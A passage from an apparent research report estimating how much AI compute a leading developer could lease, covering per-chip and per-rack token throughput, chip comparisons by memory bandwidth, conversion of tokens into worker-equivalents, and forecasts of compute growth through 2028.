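Arithmetic therefore limits the reading and memory bandwidth limits the writing. The two can overlap, because the rack can work on the next prompts while it waits for the weights. For *B* requests at a time, the total in milliseconds is

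time ≈ the longer of 1.5 × *B* and 869 + 0.5 × *B*

| Requests at once | Arithmetic | Memory | Output tokens per second | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 767 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 ms | 3,369 ms | 667,000 | 133 |

With 100 requests, the rack spends most of its time fetching weights. Adding requests spreads that time over more users until, at about 870 requests, arithmetic becomes the limit. Beyond that point, more requests only make each user wait longer.

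Epoch AI's article gives the rack's theoretical output as 610,000 tokens per second in one place and 640,000 in another. The rounded terms above give 1,000 ÷ 1.5 milliseconds ≈ 667,000. The published figures are probably lower because they come from a more detailed calculation in which attention can't fully overlap with the other work. If writing took 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic instead of 0.5, the rounded calculation would give 769,000.

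Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. This can triple the speed of generating text when memory is the limit. It doesn't speed up processing prompts, so Epoch AI puts the overall speedup at 1.6 to 2 times.

### What benchmarks do to the theory

To estimate how far real chips fall short of their ratings, Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6. The runs came from InferenceX, a public collection of tests by SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend sending data to one another.

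At 65% efficiency, the arithmetic takes 2.3 milliseconds instead of 1.5, which gives about 433,000 tokens per second per rack. The fixed delay probably explains most of the remaining gap to Epoch AI's final figure of 400,000. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure by the 27,000 GB200 racks sold by the end of 2025 gives 10.8 billion tokens per second. Adding the 21,000 racks of the newer GB300 brings the total to about 20 billion.

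| Input and output tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200s and GB300s |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 0.5 billion |

These chips make up only about 40% of the world's AI compute in H100e. Dividing 20 billion by 0.4 would badly overstate the world total, though, because older chips produce less per H100e. The calculation also assumes that all of these chips are in 72-chip racks, and it leaves out the deployment lag.

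The rack figure itself looks high. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports 12,576 tokens per second per chip in April 2026, with each user getting 36. SemiAnalysis counts input and output tokens together, and only one in nine was output, so the comparable figure is

12,576 ÷ 9 × 72 ≈ 101,000 output tokens per second per rack

This figure is a quarter of Epoch AI's 400,000. The test didn't use speculative decoding, which could raise the figure to between 160,000 and 200,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that its theoretical version overestimates benchmark results by a factor of 5 on average, but argues that the error shrinks at high output and that the benchmarks used far fewer chips than a full rack.

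Better software may close some of the gap. Interpolating between the April test results gives about 4,400 tokens per second per chip at 64 tokens per second per user. A later SemiAnalysis comparison gives 8,980. But until someone publishes a test near 400,000, the measured figure is the safer starting point for an estimate.

### H100s, A100s, TPUs and Trainium

Since memory bandwidth limits the writing, it can also be used to extend a benchmark to a chip that nobody has tested:

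output of new chip ≈ output of tested chip × (new chip's bandwidth ÷ tested chip's bandwidth)

SemiAnalysis' comparison of the B200 and H200 is a good test of this rule. Both chips ran K2.5 in eight-chip servers with the same software, the same 4-bit weights and requests of about 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens. With each user getting 26 tokens per second, a B200 processed 1,791 tokens per second and an H200 processed 1,055.

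| B200 compared with H200 | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Measured output, same number format | 1.70 |
| Memory bandwidth (8 and 4.8 terabytes per second) | 1.67 |
| H100e | 2.53 |

Bandwidth predicts the result almost exactly, while the H100e rating overstates the B200's advantage by half. The match is less close in another set of results from SemiAnalysis, where the B200 led by a factor of 1.93 at 45 tokens per second per user and 1.56 at 77.

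The rule fails when the chips use different number formats. The B200 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic and the H200 doesn't, so the H200 must convert 4-bit weights to a larger format first. In SemiAnalysis's test with these circuits in use, the B200 processed 3,879 tokens per second at 32 tokens per second per user, about 4.1 times as many as the H200. The H100e rating understates the B200's lead here, although it overstated it in the earlier comparison.

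Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, has a bandwidth of 7.37 terabytes per second, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Scaling by bandwidth from the B200 predicts that Ironwood would deliver 92% of the B200's output. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, measured 105% on a smaller model, Qwen3.5, with both chips using 8-bit numbers and serving each user 20 tokens per second. At most of the higher speeds, the TPU produced less than the Nvidia chips. Ironwood also lacks 4-bit circuits, so the fair comparison for K2.6 is with the B200's slower result.

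The table applies the rule to K2.6 with 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and about 35 tokens per second per user. The memory and bandwidth figures are the manufacturers' ratings.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | H100e | Output tokens per second per chip | Per H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80 | 2.0 | 0.32 | 43 | 135 | Scaled from H200 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 71 | 70 | Scaled from H200 |
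| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 102 | 100 | Measured |
| Trainium2 | 96 | 2.9 | 0.67 | 62 | 90 | Scaled from H200 |
| TPU Ironwood | 192 | 7.4 | 2.3 | 153 | 65 | Scaled from B200 |
| B200, 8 linked | 180 | 8 | 2.53 | 415 | 165 | Measured |
| GB200, 72 linked | 186 | 8 | 2.53 | 1,400 | 550 | Measured |

The scaled figures are the least reliable. Eight H100s or A100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves at most 140 for requests after loading K2.6. Sixteen would leave more room but would have to communicate over slower links between servers. The Trainium2 figure also assumes that Amazon's software is as good as Nvidia's. Google has tuned its TPU software for years, so Ironwood may do better inside Google than in the public tests.

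### Why H100e misstates inference capacity

Output per H100e varies more than eightfold in the table. A chip's peak arithmetic speed leaves out three things that matter for inference: its memory bandwidth, whether it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and how many other chips it can reach over fast links.

The links between chips make the largest difference. A GB200 and a B200 have almost the same ratings, but the GB200 produced over three times as much because it was in a 72-chip rack. K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameters are in separate blocks, called experts, and each token uses only a few. If four chips share the model's 384 main experts, each chip has to fetch the weights of 96, whereas with 16 chips each fetches 24 and can use each expert's weights for many more requests. But the chips then have to exchange data at every layer. According to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72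 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, the links inside a rack carry 18 times as much data per chip as the network between ordinary servers.

Some slow chips deliver more inference than their H100e rating implies because their bandwidth is high relative to their arithmetic speed. The A100 has about a third of an H100's arithmetic speed but 60% of its bandwidth, so it may produce more tokens per H100e. Nvidia's H20, a slowed-down chip for China, has 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than an H100. By the scaling rule, it would generate about 85 tokens per second, provided its slow arithmetic could process the prompts fast enough.

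Rents don't follow output closely either. At the late-November market rents of $6.53 an hour for an H200 and $9.07 for a B200, the cost per million output tokens, including reading the prompts, would be

H200: $6.53 ÷ (102 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $17.80

B200: $9.07 ÷ (415 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ $6.10

A developer serving a model like K2.6 would therefore lease H200s only when it couldn't get enough Blackwells. This is another possible reason Anthropic decided not to keep 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s.

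### Using different chips together

A developer leasing across a bloc will end up with several kinds of chips. The simplest approach is to run separate instances of the model on each kind and send each kind as many requests as it can handle. *Coral* (2026), a study of serving models on mixed cloud GPUs, explains that this approach works well, and so does dividing a model's layers into stages and giving faster chips more layers. Splitting every layer across different kinds of chips works badly because the faster ones keep waiting for the slower ones.

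Another approach uses chips with fast arithmetic to process prompts and chips with high bandwidth to generate answers. *HetCCL* (2026) tested this with chips from two manufacturers and a small model of 7 billion parameters. The mixed pair's throughput was 33% lower than that of a pair of Nvidia A800s, and its first token took up to 30% longer. Most of the loss came from the slower chip's speed rather than from communication between the two brands.

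The two stages could even run in different datacentres, as *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) proposes, but the first site would have to send each prompt's stored results to the second. *PDD* (2026) gives an example in which this takes over 180 gigabits per second, while affordable links between datacentres carry 10 to 100. In long conversations, most of the text stays the same from one turn to the next, so the second site can reuse results it already has. If it can reuse 90% of them, the required bandwidth falls to about 18 gigabits per second. Splitting the stages across sites could make A100s and other old chips more useful, but an estimator doesn't need to assume it, because separate instances already let a developer use most of the fleet.

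### Faster answers and longer prompts

The number of tokens each chip can produce depends heavily on how quickly users want their answers. In SemiAnalysis' tests of K2.6 on GB200 racks, each chip produced a total of 8,980 tokens per second when each user received 64 tokens per second, 1,545 when each received 103, and 733 when each received 141. Roughly doubling the speed for each user cut total output by a factor of 12, because each read of the weights served far fewer requests.

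A high minimum speed can also exclude older chips. The H200s in the K2.5 tests could not exceed 91 tokens per second per user at any load. On DeepSeek R1, Patel and colleagues found that a GB200 produced up to 55 times as much output as an H100 at 75 tokens per second per user. Older chips are best used for work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising documents overnight.

Higher speeds don't always favour the 72-chip racks, though. With K2.6, SemiAnalysis found that a GB200 produced 2.4 times as much as a B200 at 64 tokens per second per user, but slightly less than a B200 at 103. With DeepSeek R1 and short prompts, the GB200's lead grew from 1.15 times at 25 to 4.4 times at 125, then disappeared at about 250. Because the ratio between two chips changes with speed, an estimator who needs a different speed should look up the benchmark at that speed.

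Longer prompts reduce output because the model has more text to process for the same answer, 16 times as much when the input grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Attention also relates each token to many more earlier ones, which accounts for most of the remaining factor of 2.5 in Epoch AI's 40-fold drop. Each request also takes up more memory. At 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, a 128,000-token request needs about 4.5 gigabytes, so eight H100s with 140 gigabytes to spare could hold only 31 such requests at once.

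A test on a DeepSeek model gives the long-prompt estimate some support. Wccftech reports 226 tokens per second per GB300, 1.53 times the GB200's figure. If these are output tokens, then the chips in Epoch AI's calculation would produce

1.5 million × 226 + 1.9 million × 148 ≈ 620 million tokens per second

That is close to the 500 million Epoch AI calculated, although the models differ.

The long-prompt figure may be too pessimistic for agentic work. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but SemiAnalysis describes real agent traffic as long conversations that mostly repeat earlier text. If 90% of a 128,000-token prompt is already in memory, the chips have to process only the 12,800 new tokens. In NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, prompt reuse and other techniques together roughly tripled the output of 24 GB200s on coding tasks with contexts of about 200,000 tokens.

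### Daily peaks, failures and spare chips

Converting leased chips to tokens requires an average output per H100e for the whole fleet. OpenAI's mix of rented chips at the end of 2025, about 148 Hoppers for every 100 Blackwells, is a reasonable guide to the mix of Nvidia chips available to lease.

1. The 148 Hoppers, at an average of 87 tokens per second, produce about 13,000.
2. If half of the 100 Blackwells are in 72-chip racks and half in eight-chip servers, they produce 50 × 1,400 + 50 × 415 ≈ 91,000.
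3. These chips amount to 401 H100e, so the average is about 260 tokens per second per H100e. The Hoppers have 37% of the H100e but provide only 12% of the output.
4. TPUs and Trainium make up perhaps a quarter of the leasable compute and produce about 80 per H100e, which lowers the average to 215.
5. Speculative decoding, at the low end of Epoch AI's range, multiplies this by 1.6 to give about 340.

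The result would be about 120 if all the Blackwells were in eight-chip servers and speculative decoding added nothing, and nearly 1,100 if they were all in racks that matched Epoch AI's calculation.

These figures are for chips that are always working and always busy. No leading developer publishes how much of its fleet is out of service or how far demand falls at night, so the following allowances are assumptions. If 5% of the chips are broken or under maintenance, and the developer keeps 10% of the rest free for sudden surges, the output at the busiest hour is

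340 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 290 tokens per second per H100e

If average demand is 65% of the daily peak, the daily average is about 190. The busy-hour figure is the right basis for estimating how many copies can run at once, and the daily average for estimating how much work they get done.

SemiAnalysis warns that an operator who can use only half of a chip's peak throughput at an acceptable speed needs twice as many chips. The figures here already include this additional loss because they come from tests in which each user got about 35 tokens per second, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

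A developer can reduce the effect of daily peaks by shifting some demand to quieter times. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic has lowered its usage limits at busy times and encouraged customers to work at other times. Leasing in several time zones also helps, since chips in California can serve European customers while most Californians are asleep. The longer distance adds a fraction of a second to an answer that takes almost 30 seconds to write.

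## What does the full calculation give, and how fast is the total growing?

A leading US developer could probably have secured about 2.0 million H100e (range 0.9 to 3.5 million) within a year from the chips running in the United States and allied countries at the end of 2025. OpenAI was already using 1.74 million, so reaching 2.0 million would have made its fleet only about 15% larger. New chips matter much more, because the figure rises to about 5 million for the end of 2026 if the shares in the calculation stay the same.

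### The estimate for the end of 2025

The end of 2025 is the latest date for which Epoch AI has estimated both the world's stock of AI compute and how much of it the leading developers use. The calculation for the allied bloc follows.

1. Start with the 16 million H100e running worldwide. The allied bloc had 83% of them, or 13.3 million.
2. Subtract captive compute. About 5.8 million H100e were for hire in the United States. The allies had another 1.8 million running, of which about 1.4 million were for hire if their owners kept the same proportion as other owners outside the United States. That makes 7.2 million, or 54% of the bloc's compute.
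3. Apply the security limits. Ordinary commercial rules remove about 7%, which leaves 6.7 million.
4. To find what was open immediately, subtract the 95% that customers had under contract. About 330,000 remain.
5. To find what one developer could obtain within a year, go back to the 6.7 million and take 30%.

The last result, written with the formula for obtainable compute, is

20 million × 0.8 × 0.83 × 0.54 × 0.93 × 0.30 ≈ 2.0 million H100e

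| Total for the allied bloc | Low | Middle | High | Middle value compared with OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 0.1 million | 0.33 million | 0.7 million | 0.2 times |
| Obtainable by one developer within a year | 0.9 million | 2.0 million | 3.5 million | 1.15 times |
| Every running chip | 9 million | 13.3 million | 16 million | 7.6 times |

The first two ranges assume that the errors in the inputs are independent. The obtainable total would be 0.5 million if every input were at its low end and 4.8 million if every input were at its high end. The low value of 0.9 million is less than OpenAI already had, so it applies only to a smaller developer.

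These totals count each chip once, under the company at the end of the rental chain. The 2.0 million includes chips the developer already rents, so adding it to OpenAI's 1.74 million would count most of that fleet twice. The 330,000 open H100e, however, would add to the fleet.

Contract lengths provide a rough check on the 2.0 million. Customers other than OpenAI held about 4.6 million of the bloc's usable H100e under contract. Five-year contracts imply that 0.8% of that would come free within a year, and three-year contracts imply 7%, which gives a range of 40,000 to 320,000. Adding the open compute raises the range to 370,000 to 650,000. OpenAI would need 260,000 of these to reach 2.0 million, which is a lot to win from other bidders but possible. Anthropic, with 1.19 million, would need about 810,000, which is more than the whole amount, so it could reach 2.0 million only by renting new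 capacity or taking over other customers' leases.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input | Range | Obtainable compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's share (*d*) | 15% to 50% | 1.0 to 3.3 million |
| World compute running (*S* × *r*) | 12 to 18 million | 1.5 to 2.3 million |
| Share for hire (*h*) | 43% to 63% | 1.6 to 2.3 million |
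| Bloc's share of the world (*b*) | 77% to 88% | 1.9 to 2.1 million |
| Share left by security rules (*s*) | 85% to 97% | 1.8 to 2.1 million |

The developer's share has about three times as much effect on the result as any other input, and it depends on bidding, contracts and rivals' plans, which outsiders can't observe. A better count of foreign datacentres would barely change the result. The calculation gives 1.6 million for the United States alone and 2.3 million for the wide bloc, so even the choice of bloc has a modest effect.

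Security rules seem to matter little in the table only because the table assumes ordinary commerce. Under tight security, one developer would have 0.7 to 2.3 million H100e, and a state-run project would have about 1 million, so the developer's total could fall much less than the market's.

The largest of the three totals, the count of every running chip in the bloc, is also the least uncertain. Its high value is less than twice its low value because the count requires no guesses about contracts, captive use or bidding. An economist can therefore estimate how much work AI could do across the bloc more precisely than a developer can estimate how many chips it could rent.

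### How far off is training-run imputation?

Stewart Hunter and Taylor's method infers a developer's capacity from its largest training run, and gives 2.81e19 FLOP/s for 2025. To compare that with a fleet of chips, we need the speed an H100 achieves in training. Its peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 9.9e14 FLOP/s, and a common assumption is that training achieves 40% of peak.

2.81e19 ÷ (9.9e14 × 0.40) ≈ 71,000 H100s

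OpenAI had about 25 times as much at the end of the year. Dividing by the H100's full 8-bit speed, which defines an H100e, would compare the speed a cluster achieved with a chip's rated speed. It would give only 14,000 H100e and make the gap look like 120-fold.

Three causes can account for the factor of 25.

- OpenAI's fleet was growing. Epoch AI estimates that it rose from 386,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. With steady growth it would have been about 820,000 in mid-2025, so a run at that time would have been drawing on a fleet less than half the size. This explains a factor of 2.1.
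- About half of OpenAI's compute was serving customers, which explains a factor of 2.
- The remaining factor of nearly 6 would mean that the largest run used about a sixth of the compute for research and training. That fits with Epoch AI's finding that experiments used most of it in 2024.

The last factor is what is left over after the other two, so any error in the assumed training run also affects it. The assumed run averages 2.81e19 FLOP/s for 100 days, or 2.4e26 FLOP in total. According to Epoch AI, the largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5e26 FLOP. If OpenAI's largest run was that big, the run would have used about a third of the research and training compute.

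Imputation estimates the size of the training cluster well. The 2026 projection of 9.70e26 FLOP implies about 280,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% of their peak. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. If these were Blackwells like the ones at its Abilene site, they were equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. The error comes from counting this cluster as all of the developer's compute.

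Counting OpenAI's whole fleet instead of one training run multiplied the compute by 25, while going from that fleet to every running chip in the allied bloc multiplied it by less than 8. A forecaster who starts from the training run and corrects only for leasing would miss the larger part of the difference.

### From chips to tokens to workers

A leased H100e serving a large open model on short requests could probably average about 190 output tokens per second over the day. To convert tokens into workers, we also need to know how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. In October 2025, Epoch AI used a four-step method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks that its GPT-5 model could do.

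1. Estimate the tokens from the hardware. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100e for inference, enough for roughly 1e25 FLOP a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
2. Estimate them again from usage. ChatGPT sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, that makes 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 19 trillion.
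3. Estimate a person's tokens from the speed of thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing gives about 80 million workers.
4. Estimate them again from tasks. In tests by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. A working day would then need 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

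Epoch AI combined the two approaches and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This is equivalent to about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day, the rate the table applies to the three totals. The ranges reflect only variation in this rate, from 240,000 to 8 million tokens.

| Total for the allied bloc | Output tokens per day | Worker-equivalents, middle | Range |
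|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 5.4 trillion | 2 million | 0.7 to 23 million |
| Obtainable by one developer | 33 trillion | 12 million | 4 to 140 million |
| Every running chip | 220 trillion | 80 million | 27 to 910 million |

These figures assume that all the chips serve the model. If a developer kept half of them for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, the total would fall from 12 million workers to 6 million.

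#### Why the worker figure is the weakest step

The two approaches' estimates of the tokens needed to match one day of human work differ by a factor of 33. Uncertainty about the chips adds to this, but no input in the hardware calculation has a range nearly that wide. The number of tokens also depends on the job. GPT-5 could translate a page with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking speed would suggest, but might use millions to find one bug.

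The two token counts may not measure the same thing either. Epoch AI's 19 trillion tokens a day from 480,000 H100e is about 460 per second per H100e, more than twice the 190 used here. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's 4,000 tokens per message include some of the text the model reads. Epoch AI also compares its total with a Google figure that very likely includes input. Counting input as work would overstate how much a model does whenever someone pastes in a long document.

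Agents that work on their own for hours also need much longer prompts than the short requests assumed here. Epoch AI's figures for Blackwells imply that the number of workers would fall from 12 million to 3.6 million with 25,000-token prompts and to 300,000 with 128,000-token prompts, though reusing text already in memory would recover part of the loss.

Even a correct token count wouldn't show that the model can do the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which six recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A million copies that can each do 80% of a job aren't equivalent to 800,000 employees, because somebody still has to do the other 20%.

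A model might also become good enough only by thinking for much longer. If matching a senior engineer for a day took 80 million tokens, ten times the top of the range above, the 33 trillion tokens would be enough to match about 400,000 engineers. So the first models that match experts could be expensive to run and limited to relatively few copies, even if the same chips could run many millions of copies of a weaker model.

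The older method divides compute by the human brain's estimated speed instead of using tokens. For OpenAI in October 2025, it gives about 100,000 workers, some 60 times fewer than the token method. (Epoch AI's article gives the difference as 500-fold, which doesn't match its own figures.) The only known way to decide between the two methods is to measure how much real work a fixed number of chips completes.

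#### A newer estimate from memory chips

In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) started instead from forecasts of high-bandwidth memory, the component that most limits the production of AI chips. They calculated how many GB300s manufacturers could make with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They estimated that these chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's best models. Working around the clock, those agents would put in as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

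Those are hours of running time, so the comparison doesn't measure how much an agent gets done in an hour. Li and Bye also point out that if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenue would be only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it grew fivefold a year. Prices would have to fall a long way to create enough demand, or many agents would be idle. Anthropic's token prices nearly halved in three months of 2026, so prices are already falling.

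### How fast the stock is growing

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes an exceptional 2023, when new capacity grew about sixfold after ChatGPT's release. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the stock must eventually slow to about 2.5-fold a year too.

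This trend gives an installed stock of 45 to 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, depending on whether chipmakers sold 10 or 13 million in 2025. Some data suggest that additions have slowed further, but Epoch AI notes that the change isn't statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, ships in volume. Unit shipments alone won't grow fast enough to sustain the trend. JPMorgan expected them to grow about 1.6-fold in 2026 and 1.4-fold in 2027, so the average chip would also need to get 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast each year.

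With a stock of 50 million H100e and the same shares as in 2025, one developer could obtain about 5 million H100e at the end of 2026. OpenAI's planned spending is consistent with this estimate. Its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If spending grows smoothly through the year, it will reach about $82 billion a year by December, enough for 3.3 to 5.5 million H100e at $1.70 to $2.88 per H100e-hour. Forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May were higher, at 5 to 6 gigawatts each for OpenAI and Anthropic, or roughly 5.3 to 6.5 million H100e for OpenAI. Anthropic's spending doesn't support those forecasts, since it was close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter, enough for 1.6 to 2.7 million H100e at the same prices.

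Inference capacity is growing faster than the chip count. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold a year, because rated speed has grown 3.4-fold and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and the slower-growing of the two sets the limit in the long run. Li found that capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. If a developer kept its share of the bloc's capacity, its 33 trillion tokens a day would become 380 trillion by the end of 2027 at Epoch AI's rate and 690 trillion at Li's.

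The number of workers could grow at quite a different rate from the number of tokens. Developers keep training larger models, which need more computing per token, so the number of workers at the frontier might hardly grow. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Most of that fall comes from better models and software, so the number of workers at today's level of ability could grow far faster than the hardware.

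### The AI 2027 forecast, twenty months later

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. One of its supplements, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), made projections that can be compared with what has happened since.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 16 million running |
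| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | 45 to 53 million sold, on the current trend |
| World stock, end of 2027 | 100 million H100e | 110 to 140 million sold, on the current trend |
| Growth in the leading developer's compute | 3.4-fold a year | About 4.5-fold for OpenAI in 2025 |
| xAI's new compute in 2025 | 1.3 million H100e | Less than 0.6 million |
| Power for AI datacentres, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | About 30 gigawatts |
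| Spending on AI datacentres in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year |

Dean's forecast of the total stock was very good, but partly by luck. Dean put the stock at 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and expected it to about double in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it started lower, at under 7 million, and tripled, so Dean's high starting point partly offset the low growth rate.

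Dean's estimates of power and spending were further off. He assumed 750 watts per H100e in 2025, including cooling, but Nvidia's newest chip that year needed about 890 watts per H100e for computing equipment alone, and most of the fleet was older and less efficient. Spending is reaching the level he forecast for 2027 about a year early, but it is buying perhaps 30 million H100e instead of the 60 million he expected for that sum. His chip count for 2027 is therefore more reliable than his estimates of what those chips will cost to buy and run.

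Dean also expected the largest two or three developers to each have 15% to 20% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. That is still plausible for two of them.

### When two developers run out of room

Epoch AI works through what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute, slightly more than their share at the end of 2025, and quadrupled theirs each year while the world's total tripled. Their share after *t* years would be

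20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

which is 36% after two years, 47% after three and about 80% after five. Recent spending makes the assumed gap in growth rates reasonable. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. If each dollar keeps buying the same amount of compute, they are growing 20% to 60% faster than a stock that grows 2.5-fold, and Epoch AI's example assumes 33%.

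The two companies would run out of compute to rent well before they reached 80%. All the rentable compute in the wide bloc was about half of the world's running total at the end of 2025. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the two would need all of it after a little over three years. To grow further, they would have to build their own datacentres or persuade Google and Meta to rent out captive chips. Building is more likely, since Anthropic already plans to do it.

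After that point, a leading developer could grow only about as fast as chip production. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI hardware every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow that fast from about $1 trillion in 2027 only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Power, money and a halt in supply

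The table projects the stock under four assumptions, starting from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. The last column gives the compute one developer could obtain, which was an eighth of the world's running total in the 2025 estimate.

| Assumption | Installed, end of 2026 | Installed, end of 2027 | Installed, end of 2028 | Running, end of 2028 | Obtainable, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
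| Stock grows 3.3-fold a year | 66 million | 220 million | 720 million | 530 million | 66 million |
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 50 million | 125 million | 310 million | 250 million | 31 million |
| Spending stays at its 2026 level | 50 million | 90 million | 140 million | 125 million | 16 million |
| No new chips after 2026 | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 50 million | 6 million |

The first row's total is very unlikely because of the electricity it would need. At 550 watts per H100e, Dean's optimistic figure for 2027, 530 million H100e would need about 290 gigawatts. If 72% of that demand were in the United States, it would equal roughly 16% of the 1,350 gigawatts of generating capacity he expected the country to have in 2027. At the B300's 890 watts per H100e, the share would be 25%. The second row's total would need 7% to 12%. Building that much capacity in two years would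 be hard but may be possible.

Europe 2031 expects growth to slow for a different reason, a limited supply of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced chips. It assumes that only about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI, the chips made from 2026 onwards could draw 390 to 430 gigawatts in total. Europe 2031 therefore projects that annual growth in AI power capacity will fall from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have about 370 gigawatts.

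Limits on investment could slow growth sooner than limits on lithography. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by the five American hyperscalers was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, so further increases depend on borrowing or selling shares. The third row assumes that spending stops rising. Chips would still get about 30% more cost-effective each year, and the stock of compute would almost triple in two years.

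A fall in investment could make leasing easier for a while. Owners with unsold capacity would cut their rents, as some did in November 2026, and a developer with steady customers could take over chips that others gave up. But if investment fell because customers had stopped paying for AI, the developer would also have less money for leases.

A war over Taiwan could stop nearly all new chip supply at once. Chips already sold would keep working, and those in transit or awaiting installation would come online over the next few months. Running compute could therefore rise by about a quarter after production stopped. Chips typically last three to six years, and more than half the stock at the end of 2026 would be less than a year old, so most of it would still be usable in 2029.

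For a developer in that position, the share it could win would matter even more than now, because it could no longer grow by renting new buildings. It would have to get every extra chip from another customer, at sharply rising rents. China would be worse off than the United States because its industry is more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.
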